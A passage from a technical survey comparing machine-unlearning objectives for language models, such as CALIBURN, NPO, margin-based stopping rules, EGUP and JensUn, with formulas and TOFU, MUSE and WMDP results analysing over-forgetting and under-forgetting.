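| WGA | 2.1 | 50.4 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 41.3 |
| CALIBURN | 2.3 | 52.2 | 28.4 | 51.4 | 28.7 | 53.0 |

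CALIBURN has the best balance between forgetting and retention on both WMDP tasks, but its lead over WGA on Harry Potter is small. On WMDP biology, WGA reduced the model to chance accuracy on MMLU as well as on the biology questions, so lowering a token's weight as the model's confidence in it falls evidently does not always prevent collapse.

The stopping time also affects these figures. On WMDP, CALIBURN trained for 1.8 epochs and applied its loss to only one token in sixteen, while the competing methods ran for whole numbers of epochs. SimNPO's second epoch, for example, took biology accuracy from 54.1 to 27.1 and MMLU from 56.1 to 47.4, so stopping between the two might have given a better compromise. NPO's biology accuracy of 62.7 is also suspect, because Fan and colleagues reduced it to 26 with other settings and a retain loss.

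Yang, Zhong and colleagues count forgetting on Harry Potter as successful if it reaches at least 80 per cent of what gradient ascent achieves, and gradient ascent scores zero. That criterion rewards over-forgetting. In MUSE's setup, which used a different model, the retrained model scored 28.9 on questions about the novels. A score of 2.3 is therefore probably well below what a model never trained on them would achieve.

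On TOFU, which has a retrained model for comparison, the simpler method, WGA, did better than CALIBURN. With Phi-1.5 and a retain loss, WGA's forget quality exceeded 0.05 on the 1 and 5 per cent tasks, while CALIBURN's did so only on the 1 per cent task. After forgetting 5 per cent, CALIBURN's utility was 0.42, compared with 0.52 for both WGA and the initial model. These results, which the paper reports in an appendix, weaken its case that the new term improves on earlier token weights.

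To test the choice of reference, Yang, Zhong and colleagues switched to a dataset of 132 questions and answers about Harry Potter, each roughly 30 tokens long.

| Version | Harry Potter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 40.0 | 60.5 |
| Full CALIBURN | 0.7 | 59.1 |
| Initial model as reference, token by token | 21.2 | 60.2 |
| CALIBURN's reference, applied to whole answers | 35.0 | 60.3 |

The self-computed term clearly forgets more, with little loss in MMLU. But the frozen-reference version also started with smaller weights on memorized tokens. With $\beta=1$, the setting CALIBURN used on this dataset, every token's weight starts at 0.50 under a frozen reference. In CALIBURN it starts at $z$, which is nearly twice as large for a memorized token. The table has only one result for each version, so we can't rule out that a frozen reference with a higher learning rate would have forgotten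 as much.

The low probability of a whole answer explains the last row. A 30-token answer with an average token probability of 0.90 has a total probability of only 0.04. The reference is one minus that, or 0.96, so it is almost the constant 1 and the loss is nearly SimNPO's. The reference adapts only if the loss is computed on single tokens.

### Reference or confidence weight?

CALIBURN replaces the reference model's probability for each token with $1-z$, where $z$ is the current model's probability, and these substitutes don't add up to 1 over the possible next tokens as a model's probabilities would. If the current model gives "historical", "romance" and "crime" probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the complements are 0.10, 0.94 and 0.96, which add up to 2. No model has these probabilities, so comparing two models as explanations of a text is only a formal device here. The loss contains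 $z/(1-z)$, the odds of the recorded token against everything else the model might write, so in practice CALIBURN is gradient ascent with a confidence weight. The current version of the paper calls $1-z$ a "self-calibrated term", which is a fairer description.

The same could be said of NPO once it has done most of its work. For a single token with a small probability $z$, the weights are approximately

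$$\text{NPO: } 2\left(\frac{z}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\qquad \text{CALIBURN: } \beta z^\beta\qquad \text{WGA: } z^\alpha$$

All three are powers of the current probability. By this stage, NPO's frozen reference model contributes only a constant factor, and the exponent determines how quickly the unlearning pressure fades.

Earlier in training, removing the initial model does discard information. Suppose two tokens both have a probability of 0.30 now, but one started at 0.95 and the other has been at 0.30 all along. CALIBURN with $\beta=1$ gives each a weight of 0.30. NPO with $\beta=1$ gives 0.48 to the token whose probability fell and 1.00 to the one whose probability didn't change. NPO distinguishes the tokens, but it gives more weight to the one that the model may never have learned from the forget set. Removing the reference therefore does little harm here, because NPO was using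 the information badly.

Dropping the frozen copy also saves memory. CALIBURN's peak memory use per graphics card was 37.2 gigabytes, compared with 42.3 for NPO. A deployer who handles deletion requests one after another would also no longer need the initial model for the forget loss. If earlier requests have already lowered an answer's probability, CALIBURN's weight starts low without any record of the original probability.

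The initial model matters more outside the forget set, which NPO's reference term never protected directly because it is computed only on forget examples. Without retain data, CALIBURN lost eight MMLU points on the Harry Potter task. When Yang, Zhong and colleagues added a KL retain loss, MMLU rose to 59.5, one point below its original level, and the Harry Potter score was zero. WGA with the same retain loss kept as much of MMLU but still scored 13.3 on Harry Potter. The KL loss measures distance from the initial model on retain prompts, so CALIBURN's best result still depends on that model, even though its forget loss does not use it.

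## Can a margin tell the objective how far to go?

CALIBURN and WGA weaken the unlearning update on a token as it becomes unlikely, but they do so at the same probability for every token, whatever a retrained model would predict. Several recent methods instead measure how far the model scores the recorded token above the other tokens that could replace it. They use this margin to choose which tokens to target, and one also uses it to decide when to stop training.

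### Two kinds of margin

The reward margin in a preference loss, such as SimNPO's $\gamma$, is a constant that the developer adds to the loss. A token margin is a measurement of the model. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* defines it as the log-probability of the recorded token minus that of its strongest competitor:

$$m_\theta(t)=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\max_{v\neq y_t}\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

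The margin is positive when the recorded token is the model's most likely token and negative when another token is more likely. In the Tolvik example, which has a three-word vocabulary, the most likely alternative to the recorded token is always "romance".

| Model | "historical" | "romance" | Token margin | Gap from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.90 | 0.06 | 2.71 | +3.62 |
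| Under-forgotten | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.88 | +1.79 |
| Retrained | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Over-forgotten | 0.001 | 0.624 | −6.44 | −5.52 |
| Over-forgotten, after more training | 0.000001 | 0.625 | −13.35 | −12.43 |

The gap is positive when the model has forgotten too little and negative when it has forgotten too much. But the margin depends on only two tokens. A model with probabilities of 0.28, 0.70 and 0.02 has the same margin as the retrained model, although its KL divergence from that model is 0.58.

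A margin also needs a target before it can limit forgetting. The methods below differ mainly in the target they choose.

### Flattening the predictions

One possible target is complete uncertainty. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* proposed a forget loss that pulls each prediction $P_t$ on forget data towards the uniform distribution $U$ over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Because

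$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,U)=\log V-H(P_t)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, minimizing this divergence is the same as maximizing the model's uncertainty.

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, object that the gradient of such losses vanishes as the distribution flattens. They work directly on the logits $z$ with a loss they call logit-margin flattening:

$$\ell_f=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\Big(\max_k z_{t,k}-\frac1V\sum_k z_{t,k}\Big)^2$$

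This margin is the largest logit minus the average logit, regardless of which token has the largest. In the Tolvik example, it is 1.94 for the initial model and 0.48 for the retrained model, so the losses are 3.77 and 0.23, respectively. The loss reaches zero only when all logits are equal. Its gradient also shrinks as the logits become equal, but without the factor of about $1/V$ that weakens the entropy gradient near the uniform distribution.

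A small gap guarantees a flat distribution. If the gap is at most $\delta$, no token can have a probability above

$$\frac{1}{1+(V-1)\,e^{-\delta V/(V-1)}}$$

This holds because the other $V-1$ logits then lie on average at most $\delta V/(V-1)$ below the largest, and for a given average, the sum of their exponentials is smallest when they are all equal. NPO and SimNPO do not control the rest of the distribution in this way.

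But a retrained model doesn't predict uniformly. With a vocabulary of three words, its divergence from a uniform prediction is only 0.07. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and if the retrained model spreads its probability over the same three genres and gives almost nothing to the other tokens, the divergence is 10.7. Flattening therefore takes the model past a retrained model's ignorance, making "historical" no more likely than a semicolon.

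Entesari and colleagues protect retained knowledge with a hard constraint in place of a fixed retain weight:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_f(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal L_r(\theta)\le(1+\alpha)\,\mathcal L_r(\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the initial model and $\alpha$ is the loss of performance that the developer will accept. After a warm-up with a fixed retain weight $\lambda$, the solver raises $\lambda$ at each step where the retain loss is above the limit and lowers it, possibly to zero, where the loss is below. The optimizer then doesn't keep lowering a retain loss that is already within the limit. The constraint limits collateral forgetting but not how far the model goes in forgetting the forget set.

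The TOFU results show both effects. The table gives scores for Llama-3.2-3B after forgetting 10 per cent of the authors. "Forget success" combines the probability, ROUGE and truth ratio of the forgotten answers into one score, where higher means more forgetting. Another language model rated fluency out of 10.

| | Model utility | Forget success | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.660 | 0.083 | 9.8 |
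| Retrained | 0.645 | 0.694 | 9.7 |
| NPO | 0.514 | 0.676 | 9.3 |
| SimNPO | 0.653 | 0.196 | 9.8 |
| Logit-margin flattening | 0.680 | 0.914 | 7.8 |

Entesari and colleagues warn against forgetting more than retraining would, yet they count the highest forget success as the best. Their method forgot more than the retrained model did, and the overshoot was larger with Llama-3.1-8B (0.960 against 0.693). NPO came closest to the retrained model on the forget set but lost much of its utility. They attribute their model's lower fluency to successful unlearning, because it no longer makes coherent predictions about the forgotten authors. The retrained model, however, talks about those authors fluently and gets the facts wrong.

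The constraint worked well on TOFU, where utility ended above the initial model's at all three Llama sizes. The competing methods all used a retain weight of 1, so tuning might have helped them. The constraint worked less well on MUSE News with Llama-2-7B, where the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.555 to 0.397. This is probably because the constraint covers the average prediction loss on retain text and not the answers to questions about it.

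Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, constrain the forget loss instead, minimizing the retain loss while requiring the average prediction loss on the forget set to reach a threshold. The adjustable weight is now on the forget loss and can fall to zero once the model stays past the threshold, which turns off the forget update. Adding this control to several existing methods improved the utility left after forgetting on TOFU. The threshold gives forgetting an end point, but the developer has to choose it, and because it applies to an average, some answers can overshoot while others fall short.

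### Stopping when the recorded token no longer dominates

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, choose a milder target than a flat distribution. Under Margin Self-Correction (MASC), the recorded token only has to stop dominating its most plausible alternatives. They compare its logit with those of the $k$ most likely other tokens, a set $S_k$:

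$$m^{(k)}_\theta(t)=\beta z_{y_t}-\log\sum_{v\in S_k}e^{\beta z_v}$$

With $\beta=1$, the sigmoid of this margin is the recorded token's probability after discarding everything outside the comparison. The developer sets a limit $\rho$ on that probability, which corresponds to a margin of $\tau=\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, and a small buffer $\eta$. The forget loss for one token is the hinge

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\max\big(0,\ m^{(k)}_\theta(t)-\tau+\eta\big)$$

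On TOFU, $\rho=0.70$ and $\eta=0.25$. In the Tolvik example, with both competitors in the comparison, the hinge pushes "historical" down from 0.90 to 0.645, where the gradient is exactly zero. NPO and SimNPO would keep pushing it down. But 0.645 is still far above the retrained model's 0.20, and the limit, like CALIBURN's weight, does not depend on what the retrained model would predict for each token.

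While the hinge is active, it lowers the recorded token's logit and raises those of the $k$ competitors, with the largest increases for the strongest ones. It has no direct effect on any other logit at that position. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) had earlier proposed a bounded "inverted hinge loss", also to direct updates to a few viable replacements. The model then tends to replace the forgotten word with another plausible one. When asked to name the Karachi-born geology author (Hina Ameen), a MASC model answered "Aahan Ameerah".

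The margin also determines when training ends. At regular intervals, MASC checks 8 to 16 forget examples outside the current batch and counts the tokens still above the limit. It stops once their share is at most a tolerance $\alpha$. Training takes about 80 steps on TOFU and needs no separate evaluation of saved models. A run took 88 seconds, compared with 305 to 983 for the other methods.

Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that this condition limits verbatim recitation. If at least a share $1-\alpha$ of an answer's $T$ tokens are within the limit, the probability of the whole answer is at most $\rho^{\lceil(1-\alpha)T\rceil}$, since each of those tokens contributes a factor of at most $\rho$ and the rest at most 1. With the TOFU setting of $\alpha=0.475$, a 40-token answer that meets the condition has a probability of at most $0.7^{21}$, or about 0.0006. They acknowledge that the bound doesn't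 cover paraphrases of the answer.

A retain loss keeps the model's predictions on retain data close to the initial model's in KL divergence. The results are mixed compared with those of the retrained models.

| | Initial | Retrained | MASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, probability of forgotten answers | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| TOFU, ROUGE on forgotten answers | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| TOFU, model utility | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
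| News, VerbMem on the forget set | 57.3 | 20.3 | 1.1 |
| News, KnowMem on the forget set | 66.5 | 32.6 | 19.4 |
| News, KnowMem on the retain set | 54.9 | 55.3 | 23.1 |
| Books, VerbMem on the forget set | 99.7 | 14.5 | 0.9 |
| Books, KnowMem on the forget set | 47.1 | 30.3 | 30.9 |
| Books, KnowMem on the retain set | 69.1 | 68.7 | 65.3 |

On TOFU, the model's average word overlap stopped near the retrained model's, but the model still gave the forgotten answers too much probability. ROUGE scores also varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Forget quality was $3\times10^{-7}$, which was better than the other methods in the same tests but still a clear failure. On Books, MASC matched the retrained model's knowledge of the novels almost exactly. However, its PrivLeak of −48.9 was close to the initial model's −57.3, so its training on the novels was still detectable even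 though it could hardly recite them.

On News, MASC over-forgot heavily and lost more than half of the retained knowledge, even though its stopping rule allowed 55 per cent of the monitored tokens to stay above the limit. On Books, the rule allowed 10 per cent. This difference suggests that there is no standard tolerance a developer could reuse on a new dataset.

The size of the comparison set, $k$, also matters. Adding competitors increases their combined weight, so the recorded token can meet the condition with less suppression. On TOFU, increasing $k$ from 10 to 100 to 1,000 raised the ROUGE score on forgotten answers from 0.30 to 0.51 to 0.64. The retrained model scored 0.40, so the same rule stops below the retrained model's score at $k = 10$ and above it at the two larger values.

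Di Gennaro and colleagues also tracked the share of tokens above the limit while training with GradDiff and SimNPO. The share stayed close to its starting value under both methods, while MASC steadily reduced it over the same number of forget tokens.

### Where other methods stop

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* compares the final margins of 14 unlearning methods with the retrained model's. (The paper calls the retrained model the "reference".) For each forget answer, it finds the position where the model is most uncertain and takes the token margin there. An average over all positions would mostly reflect easy words that even the retrained model predicts with confidence. If $m(D_f)$ is the average over the forget set, the gap is

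$$\Delta=m_{\text{unlearned}}(D_f)-m_{\text{retrained}}(D_f)$$

The methods had unlearned 10 per cent of TOFU from Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (1B, 3B and 8B). The gap was positive in 41 of the 42 cases. The exception was GradDiff at 8B, whose margin ended half a unit below the retrained model's and whose general knowledge was severely damaged. At 1B, the retrained model's margin was −4.01, so the strongest competitor was typically about 55 times as likely as the recorded token. The unlearned models' margins ranged from −2.33 to −0.14. NPO ended at −2.03, where the competitor is about eight times as likely, and SimNPO at −0.59, where it is less than twice as likely.

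This looks like widespread under-forgetting, which is surprising because the same methods often over-forget on other measures. Both can happen in one model because the margin comes from only one position per answer. In the 1B models, the least likely recorded tokens had probabilities between $10^{-13}$ and $10^{-5}$. Some tokens therefore had almost no probability left, while the most uncertain one was still too likely relative to the alternatives.

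A margin above the retrained model's doesn't always mean that the model has retained the answer, either. A flat distribution has a token margin of zero, which is well above −4.01. Entesari and colleagues' flattening method is one of the 14, and at 3B it gave the recorded token average odds of about 1 to 800, compared with 1 to 310 under the retrained model. By that measure it had over-forgotten. But flattening also made the competing tokens less probable, so its margin was −0.56, compared with −4.17 for the retrained model, and it counts among the 41 cases.

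The pattern is also much weaker on MUSE News, where 11 of 13 methods ended within 1.1 of the retrained model's margin. The two that ended well above it were the flattening method and UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate a flattened version of its own predictions. Many of the 42 cases also involve similar methods, since NPO and seven of its variants make up more than half of the panel.

### Why a fading push comes to rest

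The proposed explanation starts with losses that saturate, meaning that their push on a token's logit vanishes as the token's probability approaches zero. NPO is the main example. The retain loss pulls the logit in the opposite direction because the forget and retain sets share much of their wording. On TOFU, 44 per cent of the distinct word pairs in the forget questions and answers also occur in the retain set, so suppressing a forget token also damages predictions that the retain loss protects. As the token becomes less likely, the push weakens until it only balances the pull. Training settles there, and more epochs of the same objective won't move it.

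As an example with invented numbers, suppose the push on a logit is $p(1-p)$, as under CALIBURN with $\beta=1$, and the retain loss pulls back with a constant force of 0.05. At a probability of 0.90 the push is 0.09, so the probability falls until it reaches 0.053, where the push has also dropped to 0.05. Gradient ascent's push at that point is 0.95 and still growing, so the same pull can't stop it.

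The balance explains why training settles, but not where it settles relative to the retrained model. In this example, it settles when "historical" has a probability of 0.053, while the retrained model gives the word 0.20. A stronger or weaker pull would change where training settles.

The paper fills this gap with an assumption. Its proof first notes that the strongest competitor can have a probability of at most $1-p$, and therefore

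$$m_\theta(t)\ \ge\ \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The average margin is then at least the average log-odds of the recorded tokens. The paper assumes that the retain loss holds this average above some floor $\ell_\star$, which gives

$$\Delta\ \ge\ \ell_\star-m_{\text{retrained}}(D_f)$$

The gap must be positive if the floor lies above the retrained model's margin, but the conclusion depends mostly on that condition. For saturating losses, a floor is plausible because the push fades. GradDiff, the flattening method and two others don't saturate this way, and for them the paper assumes the floor without deriving it.

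In 34 of the 42 cases, the measured log-odds were high enough to prove a positive gap without the assumption. But computing the log-odds also gives the margin, so this check confirms the observation without explaining it. The finding is best understood as a regularity on TOFU with a plausible but incomplete explanation.

### Aiming at the retrained model's margin

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* proposes Margin Calibration as the remedy, a short extra round of training for a model that has already been through unlearning. Its forget term compares each token's margin with the retrained model's margin for the same token:

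$$\mathcal L_{\text{hinge}}=\mathbb E_{D_f}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1\kappa\log\Big(1+e^{\kappa\,(m_\theta(t)-m_{\text{retrained}}(t))}\Big)\right]$$

Softplus, $\log(1+e^u)$, is a smooth version of a hinge. With $\kappa=5$, the push on a token's margin is 99 per cent of full strength when the margin is one unit above the target, 50 per cent at the target and 0.7 per cent one unit below. The push depends on the distance to the target, not on the token's probability, so it doesn't fade merely because the token has become unlikely. Each token also has its own target, whereas MASC uses a single limit for all tokens.

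A second term protects general ability on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions that overlaps with neither the forget set nor the retain set:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{Alpaca}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{retrained}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The method keeps the original unlearning loss, adds the hinge and 0.05 times this KL term, and trains for 80 steps. Both new terms require a retrained model.

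The hinge is also one-sided. It lowers a margin that is too high but doesn't raise one that is too low. This is deliberate, because forgotten content often returns when someone fine-tunes an unlearned model further, and deeper suppression made it harder to recover in the paper's tests.

The drawback is a large overshoot. At 1B, the average gap went from 2.8 above the retrained model to 30.8 below it. A few methods account for much of that average, but the median was still about 10 below. The table shows five of the 14 methods; CRNPO is one of the NPO variants.

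| Original method | Gap before | Gap after | Utility before | Utility after | Forget quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | +2.0 | −4.0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | below 0.0001 |
| SimNPO | +3.4 | −43 | 0.59 | 0.18 | below 0.0001 |
| GradDiff | +1.7 | −91 | 0.47 | 0.11 | below 0.0001 |
| CRNPO | +3.8 | −0.9 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| UNDIAL | +3.9 | +1.8 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.009 |

The hinge alone nearly stops pushing one unit below the target. But all tokens share the same weights, so pushing down tokens that are still above their targets also lowers others that have already passed theirs. The original loss also keeps pushing. The three largest overshoots occurred with GradDiff, RMU and the flattening method, whose original losses don't push less as a token becomes unlikely. After calibration, the GradDiff model answered a question about a Taipei-born author's name with a string of question marks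 and apostrophes. Many of the calibrated models also became recognizable by their unusually poor recall of the forget set.

CRNPO gives some support to the idea of a margin target. It ended close to the retrained model's margin, and so did another NPO variant, at −1.0. These were the only two calibrated models with forget quality above 0.05, which none of the 14 methods had reached before calibration. But their utility fell to 0.04 and 0.07, so getting close to the retrained model's margin on the forget set didn't prevent collateral forgetting.

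Average utility across all 14 methods fell from 0.27 to 0.11 when the same evaluation program measured both. A different program had put the earlier figure at 0.44. General knowledge declined less. For 11 of the 14 methods, MMLU scores stayed within 0.03 of their earlier level at both 3B and 8B, although three of the 1B models dropped nearly to chance.

Stopping earlier doesn't solve the problem. Halting training at a gap of −2, −5 or −10 left GradDiff's utility at zero, which suggests that the loss was acting on the wrong tokens. Another experiment multiplied the hinge by one minus the retrained model's probability for the recorded token, to spare words that any competent model would predict. NPO's utility rose from 0.21 to 0.29 and CRNPO's from 0.04 to 0.11, but GradDiff and SimNPO did worse because their original losses still applied.

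### Calibration without a retrained model

A second version of Margin Calibration needs no retrained model. It takes its target margins from the initial model and replaces the KL term with a hinge that keeps margins on retain data at the initial model's level. However, unlearning has already pushed most forget margins below their initial levels, so the forget hinge has little effect. The original unlearning loss drives most of the forgetting, while the retain hinge is meant to limit the damage.

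In the paper's experiments, this version also takes models past the retrained model's margin, but the paper's theorem doesn't cover this case. Average utility at 1B fell further, from 0.11 to 0.07, although five of the 14 methods regained some. Because the objective no longer includes the retrained model, the stopping point again depends on the original loss and the number of steps.

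## Can the objective be given a target at which forgetting is enough?

Margin Calibration has a definite target only when the developer already has a retrained model. Without one, the developer has to estimate how likely the recorded answer would be if the model had never seen the forget set. Several methods try to make this estimate or use a different target instead.

Cong and colleagues argue that existing forget losses already have implicit targets. A uniform target is correct only if the retrained model would have no preference among the possible answers. A refusal is correct only if the retrained model would refuse, and suppression only if it would give the suppressed answers almost no probability. The same problem affects retain losses that hold the model to its initial predictions, because some of its confidence on retain prompts may have come from the forget set.

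### Asking another model for a plausible wrong answer

Liu and colleagues, who showed the forget loss rising above the retrained model's, propose a method called EGUP to limit it. EGUP can be added to gradient ascent, NPO or similar losses. Its two main parts are weights that distribute the forgetting among examples and a penalty for forgetting too much.

The weights depend on how similar each forget example is to the retained data. EGUP averages the model's internal vectors for the tokens of forget example $i$ into one vector $E_i$, and compares it with the average vector $\bar E_r$ of the retain set:

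$$s_i=\cos(E_i,\bar E_r),\qquad w_i=\operatorname{softmax}_i\big(k\,e^{-s_i}\big)$$

Forget examples that are less similar to the retained data get larger weights. The reasoning is that a retrained model would still do well on an example that closely resembles retained data, such as a paraphrase of a retained sentence, so that example needs little forgetting. The paper's abstract describes the opposite rule, but its algorithm uses this one. With $k=1$, an example with a similarity of 0.5 gets only 22 per cent more weight than one with a similarity of 0.9. A further term compares each example's vector with its value at the previous step.

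For the penalty, a second language model predicts what a model without the forgotten knowledge would answer. Liu and colleagues show GPT-4o some questions, each with its recorded answer and the answer of a model that was not trained on the data, then ask it to answer new questions as that model would. For example, the recorded genre of the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is French literature. A model without that knowledge answered "Alternate History", and GPT-4o predicted "Science Fiction".

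Let $\ell(y)$ be the current model's prediction loss on the recorded answer and $\ell(y')$ its loss on this proxy answer. The penalty is

$$\mu\,\max\big(0,\ \ell(y)-\ell(y')\big)$$

The penalty applies once the recorded answer has become less likely than the proxy. The paper's pseudocode reverses this condition, which would make the penalty active from the first step, when the model still reproduces the recorded answer. In the reported runs, the penalty stayed at zero throughout the 1 per cent task and began to rise only partway through the 5 per cent task, which is consistent with the condition given here.

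The penalty therefore assumes that a retrained model would find the two answers about equally likely, which is not true in the Tolvik example. If the proxy is "romance", and "romance" and "crime" keep the proportions they have in the retrained model, the penalty begins when "historical" falls below 0.38, although the retrained level is 0.20. On TOFU the assumption seems to hold on average. Liu and colleagues found that the retrained model's loss was similar on both sets of answers and much higher on answers from an unrelated question set. Larger proxy models gave closer matches.

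### What the proxy contributes

EGUP performs best when combined with NPO and a retain loss. The table shows results on TOFU's 5 per cent task, and the "weights only" row includes the step-to-step term.

| | Forget quality, Phi-1.5 | Utility, Phi-1.5 | Forget quality, Llama-2-7B | Utility, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.0878 | 0.416 | 0.00008 | 0.591 |
| Proxy penalty only | 0.0061 | 0.432 | 0.00008 | 0.602 |
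| Weights only | 0.6284 | 0.411 | 0.7126 | 0.606 |
| Both | 0.7934 | 0.426 | 0.9647 | 0.620 |

The proxy explains little of the rise from 0.0878 to 0.7934. Using the weights alone gives 0.6284, and the remaining difference corresponds to about two questions in 200. The proxy penalty adds a small gain in utility, but on its own it lowered forget quality on Phi-1.5. It is unclear why such mild weights help so much. As written, the weights in a batch add up to 1, which weakens the whole forget loss relative to the retain loss, and this may account for part of the gain.

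MUSE Books gives better evidence that the proxy restrains over-forgetting. With the weights alone, VerbMem fell to 4.9 and KnowMem on the forget set to 13.5, far below the retrained model's 14.3 and 28.9. Adding the penalty raised these scores to 7.8 and 17.7, closer to the retrained model's but still well below them. It also raised the score for retained knowledge from 31.6 to 38.8.

EGUP doesn't reliably prevent collapse. When Liu and colleagues tested plain gradient ascent on the 10 per cent task with Llama-2-7B, utility was zero with or without EGUP. On MUSE News, GradDiff alone scored 22.4 on retained knowledge, but with EGUP it scored zero on that measure and on both forget measures.

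A more basic problem is that the examples shown to GPT-4o of answers without the forgotten knowledge came from the retrained model, which a developer wouldn't have. Liu and colleagues say they did this only for controlled analysis, and that in practice the examples could come from earlier successful unlearning jobs. But a developer would need a way to know that those jobs had succeeded. If they had over-forgotten, the proxy answers would carry the error into the next job. The reported results don't show how well EGUP works without a retrained model.

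### Using data the model has never seen

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, avoid this dependence by using held-out data, though they tested this only on image classifiers. For each batch of forget images, they draw held-out images with the same mix of classes, average the initial model's predictions on them, and train the model towards that average on the forget images. The initial model was trained on the forget set, but the target uses only its predictions on images it was not trained on.

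They removed a random 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from the initial model. An attack that tries to recognize training images then had an AUC of 51.0 per cent on the unlearned model, compared with 50.2 on the retrained model and 59.5 on the initial model. The unlearned model's test accuracy was 90.6 per cent, compared with 93.8 for the retrained model.

The target is crude because every image in a batch gets the same one. If a batch contains all ten classes equally, the average gives each class roughly 10 per cent, whereas a retrained classifier still classifies most cat images correctly. The model still classified 96.7 per cent of the forget images correctly, so the retain loss evidently prevents it from reaching that target. For language models, one could give the initial model the same question about an author who appears nowhere in its training data,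 and use its distribution over answers as the target.

### Training towards a fixed answer

A developer can avoid estimating the retrained model by simply choosing what the model should say. Singh and colleagues do this in their method JensUn, which trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea". Earlier refusal training also had a definite target, but it used the ordinary training loss. JensUn uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average:

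$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The target $y'$ repeats "No idea" until it is as long as the recorded answer. At each position, the loss compares the model's prediction with a distribution $\delta_{y'_t}$ that puts all its probability on the target token:

$$\ell_f=\sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y'_{<t})\,\big\|\,\delta_{y'_t}\big)$$

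Each term lies between 0 and $\log 2$. A similar loss on retain prompts keeps the model close to the initial model's predictions.

Ordinary refusal training is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the same target, so the difference lies in the gradients. If the model gives the target token a probability of $q$, the total size of the gradient on the logits is

$$\text{KL: } 2(1-q)\qquad\qquad \text{JSD: } q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

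| Probability of the target token | KL gradient | JSD gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.00 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

At the start, "No idea" is an unlikely answer, so KL's gradient is largest just when the retain loss can't counter it. The retain loss has a gradient of zero until the model has moved away from the initial model. JSD's gradient starts small, but that doesn't necessarily mean small steps, because AdamW, the optimizer Singh and colleagues used, rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients. The balance between the two losses probably matters more. In their measurements, the forget and retain gradients stayed similar in size under JSD, whereas under KL the forget gradient was much larger early on, and the quality of the model's general answers dropped and didn't recover.

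On questions about minor historical topics, JensUn reduced the share that Llama-3.2-3B could answer from 76 per cent to zero. Its answers to general requests were nearly as good as the initial model's, with a win rate of 0.48. The KL version left 1 per cent answerable but had a win rate of 0.36. Accuracy on held-out questions about related topics fell from 60 to 56 per cent with JensUn and to 51 with KL. The two versions share a target, so these results are good evidence for JensUn's choice of divergence, although the learning rates also differed.

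The refusals spread only a little to neighbouring topics, where 4.2 per cent of 4,000 answers were refusals or broken repetitions of refusal words. The rate was 9 per cent for topics near the Cod Wars and 0.5 per cent for space missions. These questions came from the retain set used in training, so the rate on new questions could be higher. Collateral forgetting was worse on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. After JensUn removed ten people from Phi-3 Mini, accuracy on questions about related knowledge fell from about 60 to 41–42 per cent, while the win rate was 0.52.

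JensUn has a stopping point because its loss and gradient both reach zero once the model always says "No idea". But the retrained model would guess a genre for Tolvik, so its answers would never match those of a model that always refuses. The target that makes JensUn stable therefore counts as over-forgetting under the strict definition.

### A preferred distribution made from the model's own predictions

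*Distribution Preference Optimization* gets its target from the model itself. Qin and colleagues want to restore the preferred side that NPO dropped, but without having to write replacement answers, because writing them takes knowledge of the subject. Their method, DiPO, compares two next-token distributions instead of two written answers.

To make the pair, DiPO takes the model's logits $z$ and copies the largest of them (for example, the top 5 per cent) into a vector $m$ that is zero everywhere else. The preferred distribution $\pi_w$ weakens these tokens and the rejected one $\pi_l$ strengthens them:

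$$\pi_w=\operatorname{softmax}(z-\alpha m),\qquad \pi_l=\operatorname{softmax}(z+\alpha m)$$

Write $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi')$ for the KL divergence summed over the positions in an answer. The forget loss for one example is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[D(\pi_l\|\pi_\theta)-D(\pi_w\|\pi_\theta)\big]-\beta\big[D(\pi_l\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-D(\pi_w\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

The first bracket grows as the model moves towards $\pi_w$ and away from $\pi_l$. The second contains the reference model and is constant for a fixed pair. At the first step the two brackets cancel, so every example starts with the same weight, as in NPO. The retain loss is the same formula with the two distributions swapped.

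The preferred distribution looks like a target, but the loss doesn't stop there. Writing out the divergences shows that the first bracket depends on the current model only through

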